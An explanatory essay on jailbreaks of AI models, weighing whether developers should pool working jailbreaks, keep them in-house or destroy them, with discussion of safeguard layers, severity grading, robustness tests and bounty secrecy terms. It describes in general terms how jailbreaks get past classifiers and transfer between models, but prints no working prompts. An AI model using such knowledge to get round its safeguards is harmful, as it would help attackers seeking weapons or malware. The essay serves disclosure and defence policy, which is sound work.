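# Should working jailbreaks be pooled across AI developers or destroyed?

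## What jailbreaks are and what can be done with a working one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop people from misusing it. A well-guarded model that normally refuses to help with malware or a dangerous virus will help when jailbroken. People find jailbreaks by trial and error, through paid testing and, more recently, with automated search. The same text that shows a developer the gap in a model's safeguards also lets an attacker exploit it.

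Whoever finds a working jailbreak, or receives a report of one, has to decide whether to share it with other developers, keep it in-house or delete it. Sharing could help other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, but it also creates more copies that somebody could steal or misuse. How much weight each reason deserves depends a good deal on how safeguards work and what it takes to repair them.

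### The layers of safeguards

Large developers combine several defences. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. They also review past conversations for patterns of misuse and control who gets access. Anthropic listed all of these defences for its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar set.

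Testers call trained refusals "model-level" safeguards and the machinery around the model, such as classifiers, "system-level" safeguards. Whether a jailbreak works can depend on which of these are running. In October 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio received several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, though earlier models tested in the same way had refused. Versions with the full production safeguards consistently refused, so the classifiers were blocking requests that the model itself would mostly have answered. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A report that "the model was jailbroken" is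 therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were running.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ greatly in what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them by how far they reach past the company's classifiers. Anthropic sets these classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. Those probably harmless requests make up what the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within this margin, so it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them.

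The case that prompted this account began when researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The discovery led to export controls and a suspension of the model lasting nearly three weeks. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. The company has an interest in playing down flaws in its own product, but it offered a test that others can repeat. In that test, weaker models already on the market found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The industry has no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity, though Anthropic and several partners have drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

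Universal jailbreaks worry defenders most because serious harm usually takes many steps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information out of a model, rather than a single offensive reply. "Universal" refers to the range of requests for which the jailbreak works on a given model. The jailbreak may or may not also work on other companies' models, a separate property known as transfer.

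### How developers fix a jailbreak

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by rewriting the faulty lines of code, which removes the flaw from every updated copy. A jailbreak can't be traced to faulty lines, so the developer has to retrain a classifier, or the model itself, to recognise the attack and others like it. Retraining improves the chance of blocking the next attempt but doesn't guarantee it.

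For example, Anthropic fixed the Amazon bypass by training an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic said, the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model. This is hard to avoid, because a classifier in effect draws a boundary through all possible requests, and moving the boundary far enough to block a disguised attack also blocks some harmless requests that resemble it.

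Some jailbreaks have no quick fix. When an attack exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to remedy, Anthropic counts that as a reason to rate it more severe. A fix also may not last, because each new model comes from a new round of training, which can weaken the resistance its predecessor had. OpenAI's summary of the safety of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance", which led the company to adjust how the models handle high-risk requests.

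The developer of a hosted model has one advantage over a software vendor. The model runs on the developer's own servers, so a new classifier protects every user at once, and nobody has to install anything. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have this advantage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explained in December 2025 that the developer cannot patch copies that other people run, and that those people can easily remove the trained refusals and turn off any classifiers.

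"After the fix" is therefore a vaguer point in time than it sounds. Once a developer has fixed a jailbreak, it rarely works on the current version of that developer's model, but it may still work on a rival's model, an open-weight model, or the same developer's next release.

### How robust current models are

AISI, the British government body that tests leading AI models, has the longest public record of trying to break their safeguards. In May 2024 it found every model it had tested "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", Cybersecurity Dive reported. By December 2025 it had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the forbidden information these jailbreaks drew out was about as accurate as a model without safeguards would give. But for some systems, they had become much harder to find. AISI measures the difficulty by how long its experts take to find a jailbreak.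 The times it has published and those Davies gave in the talk vary enormously.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes, older system | Over 7 hours, newer system |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes, other harmful requests | About 5 hours, biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers (biological misuse) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

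People often quote the roughly fortyfold rise in the top row, but it should be read with care. It compares the time testers took to find and apply an already public attack on the older system with the time they took to invent one on the newer system. Davies also called time "a pretty rough metric". The increase still seems real, at least for biology at the companies that have invested most. It does not show a general trend, because the same experts could still break a well-defended model in ten minutes by asking about something else.

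More capable models have so far been only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. AISI compared models' resistance in a public attack competition, which it ran with the testing company Gray Swan, with their scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Greater capability can even reduce robustness if the model can follow a conversation that a weaker classifier monitoring it cannot. AISI concluded that robustness comes mostly from the effort developers put into their defences. If that is right, defenders are short of knowledge about attacks and staff time to act on it, and waiting for better models will not supply either.

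The best defences pulled further ahead in 2026. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, which is a real barrier to a curious amateur but only a small one to a criminal group or a state. In September, OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the time on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

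Attackers' methods have improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes.

AISI has not issued a second Trends Report, and its comparison across developers still rests on testing up to late 2025. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra, but its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers runs with the cyber safeguards disabled. Those runs measure how well the model can attack a network, not how hard the public version is to jailbreak.

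### What a jailbreak record contains

A developer's file on a jailbreak usually contains the exact prompt, a description of the method, the harmful output the model produced, and the fix. People often treat these as a single object when they talk about sharing or deleting "a jailbreak". All of them can be information hazards, meaning risks that arise from the spread of true information, but they are hazardous in different ways and for different lengths of time.

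The exact prompt is the most immediately usable part of a jailbreak, because anyone can paste it in and try it without understanding why it works. It also goes out of date fastest, because a retrained classifier is most likely to recognise the exact wording it was trained on.

A description of a jailbreak's method takes more skill to exploit than the prompt itself, but a capable reader can use it to write new prompts, including ones that no classifier has processed. The description can therefore stay dangerous long after the original wording has stopped working. For the same reason, it is probably what another developer would most want.

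A harmful output, such as a working exploit or a sound laboratory protocol, is as dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak as it was before. Anthropic recognises this by scoring the technique, which it also calls a "recipe", separately from what the technique produces. A new, critical vulnerability in widely used software could require an urgent response even if the jailbreak that exposed it was narrow or unreliable. Defenders have some use for harmful outputs, since classifiers that check answers need examples of bad ones. But defenders mostly need to know that the model complied, and the full text adds little to that.

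Releasing a fix can also reveal the flaw. In software, attackers sometimes work backwards from a patch to the flaw it closes. A classifier that stays on the developer's servers reveals less, because outsiders can only probe it. But the examples used to train it are likely to include many variants of the attack, so a company that shares them to help others repair their models also shares the jailbreak.

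### Who holds jailbreaks, and the four things they can do

Developers hold the jailbreaks that their own staff find and those that outsiders report, for instance through Anthropic's programme on the reporting platform HackerOne. Sometimes one company holds a jailbreak for another's model, as Amazon did with Fable 5. Testing organisations such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan also build up collections, as do government institutes, including AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hobbyists post theirs on social media, often within days of a model's release. Criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret, and estimates of their holdings are largely guesswork.

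A holder who wants to act responsibly has four basic options. Pooling puts working jailbreaks in a collection that several developers can use. Siloing keeps a jailbreak inside the organisation that found or received it. Destruction means deleting every usable copy, usually after a fix. Publication makes the jailbreak available to everyone, including attackers.

Two of these options, publishing a jailbreak and destroying it, are irreversible. Once a jailbreak is destroyed, nobody can consult it, even if the weakness returns in a later model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found earlier, which only a company that has kept them can do. Siloing a jailbreak leaves the choice open, but the holder has to guard it in the meantime. Holders can also destroy only the copies they control. At least two companies and the US government had seen the report on the Amazon bypass by the time Anthropic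 had fixed it.

These policies can be combined. A developer could delete the harmful output on the day it arrives, share a description of the method with a few trusted rivals, and keep the exact prompt to itself for testing. It could publish minor jailbreaks and silo universal ones. A group of developers could also pool jailbreaks for a fixed period, during which each member tests and repairs its models, and then delete all copies. This would keep much of the benefit of sharing while limiting how long the collection exists. However, it would depend on every member deleting its copies, and members could not easily check that the others had done so.

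## The case for pooling jailbreaks across developers

Supporters of pooling argue that a jailbreak that works on one company's model is likely to work on others, because developers train their models on much the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. Companies that don't know about the jailbreak can't fix the weakness it exploits.

The value of a pool depends largely on how often jailbreaks transfer between models, and there is some evidence that they do. In September 2026 a guest on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and then used successfully on the most advanced systems. An attacker can therefore practise on a private copy, where no company is watching, and use the result on a commercial model. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*,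 Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report research by one of them in which combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.) The techniques worked on two of the four leading models in the study.

### Separate searches for the same flaw

Without a pool, every developer has to discover a shared flaw for itself, and its models stay vulnerable at least until it does. This delay is probably a greater loss than the money wasted on repeated discovery. AISI's experts needed only hours to break the systems they timed, and even a jailbreak that costs tens of thousands of dollars to find is cheap for a company that trains frontier models.

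Suppose six developers' models share a flaw, and each developer, searching alone, would take six months on average to find it. If the searches are independent and a discovery is equally likely at any moment, the first developer will find the flaw after one month on average (6 ÷ 6), and the last after almost fifteen, or 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6). If the developers pool their findings, all six can start on a fix after the first month. If they don't, an attacker who knows the method can keep using it on at least one of the six models for more than a year.

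The real gain would be smaller than calculated. Safety teams read the same papers and try similar ideas, so the gaps between their discoveries are probably shorter than assumed. A flaw that looks the same in two models may also need different repairs. And a developer that expects to receive other companies' jailbreaks has less reason to pay for its own search, which would delay the first discovery for everyone.

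*On closed-door AI safety research* makes the argument from duplicated effort about safety research in general. When companies keep safety work internal, each has to build its own version of every research team, and outside researchers have to guess which problems the companies have already solved. A company may also release a model that a rival's unpublished technique would have made safer. The essay also warns that if the company that wins the race to build powerful AI has poor safety standards, its rivals' better, unpublished methods will have done little good.

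The essay's evidence that companies deliberately hoard safety research is thin. It is mostly remarks from current and former employees, and the essay itself suggests that most unpublished research stays that way for lack of time. The essay also mentions that secrecy may have a benefit, because a company that can't borrow its rivals' safety work has to build its own team, which may then understand the company's defences better.

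The essay excludes successful jailbreaks from its argument for openness because publishing them could help malicious people. A closed pool avoids part of that problem by keeping the jailbreaks out of public view. But the general case for openness still applies more readily to defences than to attacks. A company takes less risk by explaining to a rival how it trains its classifiers than by handing over a prompt that still works.

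### Attackers who share and developers who can't keep up

Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only while attackers don't have it, and supporters of pooling doubt that attackers will go without it for long. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. If attackers teach each other while developers work alone, each developer has only its own knowledge to defend against the combined knowledge of many attackers. These reports establish that dangerous groups use jailbreaks and pass on the skill, but not that they have the particular jailbreaks developers keep in-house. Whether they have those matters more for deciding whether to pool them.

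Pooling would also help developers that can't afford a large team to attack their own models. Better-defended companies have a reason to care about this, because someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. The two weaker models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each cost under $300 to jailbreak. FAR.AI launched the leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so much of the knowledge the weaker companies need exists elsewhere in the industry.

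However, they may already have access to that knowledge. Google, which makes Gemini, is a large developer. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports a clearer example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of its V4-Pro model in 98 to 100% of attempts across every type of harm tested. A public jailbreak for the previous model also worked unchanged on V4-Pro, and DeepSeek could have found it without a pool. Pooling does much less for a developer that leaves known flaws open than for one that wants to fix its models but can't find enough of the flaws.

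### How the Frontier Model Forum came to share jailbreaks

The main working pool belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six companies are still its only members. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a new member must have the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. The first condition excludes most of the small developers that might gain from a pool. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

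Developers had warned one another about jailbreaks before they had a formal agreement to do so. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025, mentions preliminary briefings on several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, and did the same for OpenAI's reports on how criminals and governments were misusing its models. These warnings show that rivals can share sensitive findings with little formal process. But a company that is about to publish a jailbreak gives up little by giving competitors a head start on the repair, because everyone else will learn the method anyway. Sharing a jailbreak that it could have kept secret indefinitely is a bigger concession.

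Channels between companies matter more because the people who find jailbreaks often can't warn every affected developer. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly let a researcher tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. The company that receives the report may therefore be the only party free to pass it on. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 does let researchers tell other affected companies.

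### What the agreement covers

All the members signed the agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers. It is voluntary. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that every member was party to this "side agreement". Members share information in three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks belong here, along with tampering with the data that a model learns from.
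- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models. Members can share details of who is behind an attack, how it works and the technical traces it leaves.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

One incident can produce information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to get a working cyberattack out of a model, the prompt is evidence of a vulnerability, the criminal's user account is evidence of a threat, and the attack itself may reveal a capability that the developer hadn't expected.

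The agreement also restricts how a company may use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve the detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adapt training to close known safety gaps, including with artificial examples |
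| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, automated or manual |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and support independent testing |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot misuse, unauthorised access and unusual behaviour |
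| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix flaws in its own systems |

A company that receives a jailbreak under these rules can try it on its own model, add it to the tests for future releases and generate variants of it to train a classifier. It can't advertise that a rival's model failed, because every permitted use has to serve safety or security. The rules still allow defenders a wide range of uses, and "safety research" in particular could cover a great deal.

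The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep the exchanges confidential, protect the companies' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. It hasn't described these systems in detail or said publicly who checks that members keep to the permitted uses, whether a member must share any particular finding, or how long recipients may keep a jailbreak. The storage time is especially relevant to the choice between pooling and destruction, because the longer the collection is kept, the more time there is for it to leak.

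### What members have exchanged and what comes next

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged every kind of information covered by their agreement, including "jailbreak repositories". The phrase suggests that they shared whole collections, not only warnings about single attacks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

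The companies also use the Forum to protect their businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through it to detect Chinese competitors that extract large numbers of answers from their models to copy them. This example shows that sharing through the Forum works when members face a common threat. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because a company that shares them may mostly be helping a competitor improve its product.

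The Forum plans to include more companies. Its February update announced a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and further channels for governments and others as needed. The Forum also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Its May brief repeated the aim of including more companies and described sharing with governments as something to explore. If the pilot goes ahead, it could reach developers with far weaker reporting systems than members have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with partly blacked-out evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

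There has been little news about the exchange since May. The May brief promised further updates over the coming months, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to the end of July, includes no later report on information sharing. In June testimony, Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share. Meserole also warned against volume for its own sake, since many minor findings can obscure the important ones.

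The most relevant step since then is a common way to grade jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum had released a first version, for cyber jailbreaks, by 10 November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), published that day, compares it to the standard scoring system for software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating that combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will test whether different assessors arrive at similar ratings. If they do, members could agree on which jailbreaks to fix first. The framework doesn't yet cover biological or chemical misuse.

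### Why the Forum's success is still untested

In its May brief, the Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". That may well be true, but the Forum gives no figures to support it. It hasn't published how many jailbreaks members shared, how many of those worked on a recipient's model, how quickly fixes followed or how anyone measured the improvements. It also hasn't said whether all six companies contribute or a few supply most of the material.

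Without such figures, outsiders cannot separate the pool's effect from everything else that happened that year. The members hired testers, ran their own reward programmes and trained new classifiers, so some of their models would have become harder to jailbreak without any exchange. A recipient may also have already known about a shared jailbreak, in which case the pool added only a duplicate.

Comparing Forum members with non-members doesn't settle the question either. Of the four models that FAR.AI tested in July 2026, the two that held up came from members, Anthropic and OpenAI, while Grok came from a non-member. But Gemini broke about as easily as Grok, even though Google had signed the agreement sixteen months earlier, so membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Four models are too few to tell whether it helps, especially since the Forum admits only companies with a record of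 safety work, which could itself explain stronger safeguards.

The Forum could test whether sharing helps without revealing any jailbreak. For each one, members could record when they shared it, whether it worked on each recipient's model, whether the recipient already knew of it and when the recipient fixed it. Publishing only the totals would give attackers very little information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support routine sharing through the Forum but also ask it to disclose how much members use the channel. Even that number would show whether the "repositories" are a regular supply of new attacks or a few old collections that were shared once.

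## The case for keeping jailbreaks in-house or destroying them

Opponents of pooling worry about leaks. A jailbreak that six companies hold can leak from any of them, and a thief who copies a shared collection gets every member's findings at once. This worry can justify either keeping a jailbreak in-house or destroying it. Developers that collect jailbreaks commonly keep them in-house, but almost no one publicly argues for destroying them.

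### The information-hazard argument

The argument's main concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm. A data hazard is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. The exact prompt of a jailbreak fits the description of a data hazard, and an account of its method fits that of an idea hazard.

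Bostrom also described an attention hazard, the risk of pointing out the most potent information among what people could already find. An attacker has many methods to try and doesn't know which will work. With access to a collection in which experts had graded each jailbreak by severity, the attacker could skip much of that search. So even jailbreaks already on social media could become more dangerous in a well-organised pool.

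Applied to jailbreaks, the case against sharing has four premises:

1. A working jailbreak is a tool that somebody could use to cause serious harm.
2. Each additional holder adds a way for it to escape.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. Developers can't quickly fix some of the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

The conclusion is that whoever has a working jailbreak should give it to as few others as possible. This follows only if a leak would do more expected harm than sharing would prevent, and neither the premises nor Bostrom's paper establishes that. The paper leaves policy open and allows that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing.

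### How well the premises hold

The work it takes to make a jailbreak is the best evidence that a finished one is a valuable tool. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which testers tried to get answers to eight chemical weapons questions past an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Someone who stole one of their jailbreaks would avoid most of that work.

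The thief would still have some work to do, since even testers who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. The answers they extracted were also usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, although Anthropic thinks this is largely because testers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. The premise is therefore sound for universal jailbreaks of well-defended models, but much weaker for minor jailbreaks or for a model that anyone can break for under $300.

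Sharing a jailbreak with more developers raises the chance that it leaks. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with one holder (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 45% with six (1 − 0.98³⁰). The 2% is invented, and real companies are not equally secure, so the least careful one could account for most of the risk.

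By the same calculation, the risk of a leak depends as much on how long the jailbreak is kept as on how many companies hold it. If six companies each keep it for one month and then delete it, the chance of a leak is about 1%, compared with 10% for one company that keeps it for five years. A leak in the first month would probably do more damage, because fewer models would have a fix by then. Even so, a company that objects to pooling because of leaks should also question whether to keep its own old jailbreaks.

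A jailbreak cannot be taken back once it is released, so its holder has a reason to keep it in-house and decide later. But waiting can also lead to irreversible harm if an attacker uses the same weakness against a rival developer that received no warning. The risk of an irreversible release therefore favours secrecy only when attackers are unlikely to have the jailbreak already.

How long a fix takes depends on the attack. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack on a fundamental weakness might require new defences and take weeks to months to fix. In its tests, training a new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluation took another hour or two. The company expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available for no more than one day in every five to ten. A single leaked jailbreak with no quick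 fix could be available for longer than that. However, a rival with the same weakness would also need weeks or months to repair it, so an early warning would help the rival most in these cases.

Anthropic's ranking of threats gives some support to keeping jailbreaks in-house. The company considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the most important route to misuse. It thinks an attacker is less likely to find a private one or buy one on the black market, because that jailbreak would have to stay hidden from everyone looking for jailbreaks to report or post. On this view, keeping a jailbreak out of public circulation prevents most of the danger. This reasoning depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find, and developers' terms for accepting reports affect whether they do.

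### What the bounty programmes keep secret

OpenAI and Anthropic buy weapons-related jailbreaks through bounty programmes with broad secrecy terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, asked participants for a single prompt that would make a model answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Its non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would make the programme permanent and private, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants still have to sign an agreement.

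Anthropic's programme has similar restrictions. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered selected researchers up to $25,000 to attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms under which participants need the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". A researcher who finds a flaw could therefore still need permission to mention it years after Anthropic has fixed it.

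Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws differently from jailbreaks. Its general bug bounty terms, published in May 2026, support researchers' right to disclose what they find once both sides have agreed on timing. Researchers may also report similar flaws to other organisations. The programme excludes jailbreaks and directs people who find them to a separate email address.

Outsiders have some ways to report a dangerous jailbreak without joining a bounty program. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, but no promise of a reward, a reply or a date by which the company will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty program, or won't promise permanent silence, has nowhere to disclose a weapons-related jailbreak safely to developers. That seems too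 strong for Anthropic.

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Many AI companies never ask outsiders for jailbreaks, so they aren't withholding them from other developers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI-specific problems. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, but eight of them excluded jailbreaks and only three accepted them.

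Eleven policies are a small sample, and a company whose policy doesn't mention jailbreaks may still act on a report. The study covers policies up to August 2025 and couldn't examine private programmes. Its finding still fits more recent practice at the largest developers. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public safety bounty that excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to its private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have.

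According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google doesn't consider a reward programme the right format for "content-related issues", which it says include jailbreaks, and asks users to report them through the product instead. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful uses of an AI product that are already possible with other tools.

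The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session makes sense for ordinary security, where the main concern is an attacker reaching someone else's account or data. It makes less sense for weapons, because the victims are people outside the session. Google is probably right that it can't prevent every jailbreak, but software companies accept reports of individual flaws without expecting to eliminate them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes need long-term effort, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

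They also tried Google's in-product reporting. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, which produced no acknowledgement, or fill in a legal complaint form, which came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither option let them describe a jailbreak's method. These forms could work for reporting an offensive reply, but not for reporting a universal jailbreak.

None of Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks is about information hazards, and the exclusion is a poor way to limit those hazards. It leaves the jailbreak with the person who found it, who has no agreement with the company and may well post it online. A developer that wants to keep jailbreaks out of circulation has to be willing to receive them first.

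### Whether secrecy protects the public or the company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize the bounty terms, agree that a researcher who publishes a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help someone cause serious harm, and they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They object to the breadth of the agreements, which they say protect companies' reputations more than the public.

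Developers have a reasonable case for keeping a jailbreak secret after fixing it. In a test that Anthropic reported, training a classifier on variants of earlier jailbreaks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but a determined attacker who tries thousands of times could still succeed. A published method may also work on another company's model or on the developer's next one. Keeping "even resolved ones" secret is therefore less unreasonable than it sounds, at least for the prompt and a detailed description of the method.

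Confidentiality can also make people more candid. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. Safety staff who expected outsiders to read every record might likewise describe weaknesses less bluntly. Sometimes the companies with the flaws ask for secrecy themselves. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organisations use its models to find flaws in their own software. An Anthropic spokesperson told Techzine that partners had requested confidentiality and did not want to become targets. Anthropic later loosened the confidentiality terms so that partners could share findings more widely, including with regulators and the public.

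None of this justifies forbidding a researcher to say that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it. An attacker would learn little from those facts, but customers and governments could use them to judge the product. In software security, researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and could warn other affected parties in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone should have to promise silence before telling a company about its flaws.

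Anthropic runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, so it can work without such a promise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government intervened, and they doubt that the severity of the risk explains it. They may be underrating severity. Software makers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen as quickly. That could justify stricter handling of biological prompts, though it wouldn't justify hiding how many jailbreaks the company had fixed.

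Bostrom takes information hazards seriously, but he still warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He also points out that clumsy suppression can backfire by signalling that a secret is valuable. Bounties that require secrecy can backfire too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead of accepting indefinite silence, and they quote a qualified researcher who was put off by OpenAI's agreement. If strict terms drive such people away, developers hear about fewer jailbreaks and more of them become public.

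### The case for destruction

A developer that keeps its jailbreaks in-house has to guard a growing collection of them. Destroying them would remove that burden, but no developer, testing organisation or prominent researcher appears to have argued publicly for deleting every working jailbreak after a fix, or to follow such a policy. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had instead kept jailbreak attempts from earlier bounty testing and used them to compare its classifiers. An older version blocked 93.1% of the attempts, and the version it was about to release blocked 98.3%.

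The premises of the information-hazard argument still support a good case for deletion. A developer gets the most use from a jailbreak prompt while working on a fix. Once a retrained classifier recognises the attack, the classifier contains much of what the developer learned from the prompt, and is harder to turn back into a usable attack. The prompt is then less useful for defence, but it can still be stolen for as long as the file exists.

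Deletion also removes the need to trust whoever controls the file later. Bostrom makes a similar point about government databases, which may be safe with the government that builds them but dangerous under a later one. A company with excellent security today could lose its best staff, cut its budget or change owners. Deleting the file prevents it from leaking from the company after any of these changes, which a researcher's nondisclosure agreement can't do.

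The objections to destroying a jailbreak are strong. The company loses a ready-made test for its next model, and it can't make the person who found the jailbreak forget how it worked. If other developers' models have the same weakness, deleting the prompt before telling them also removes the easiest way to prove it.

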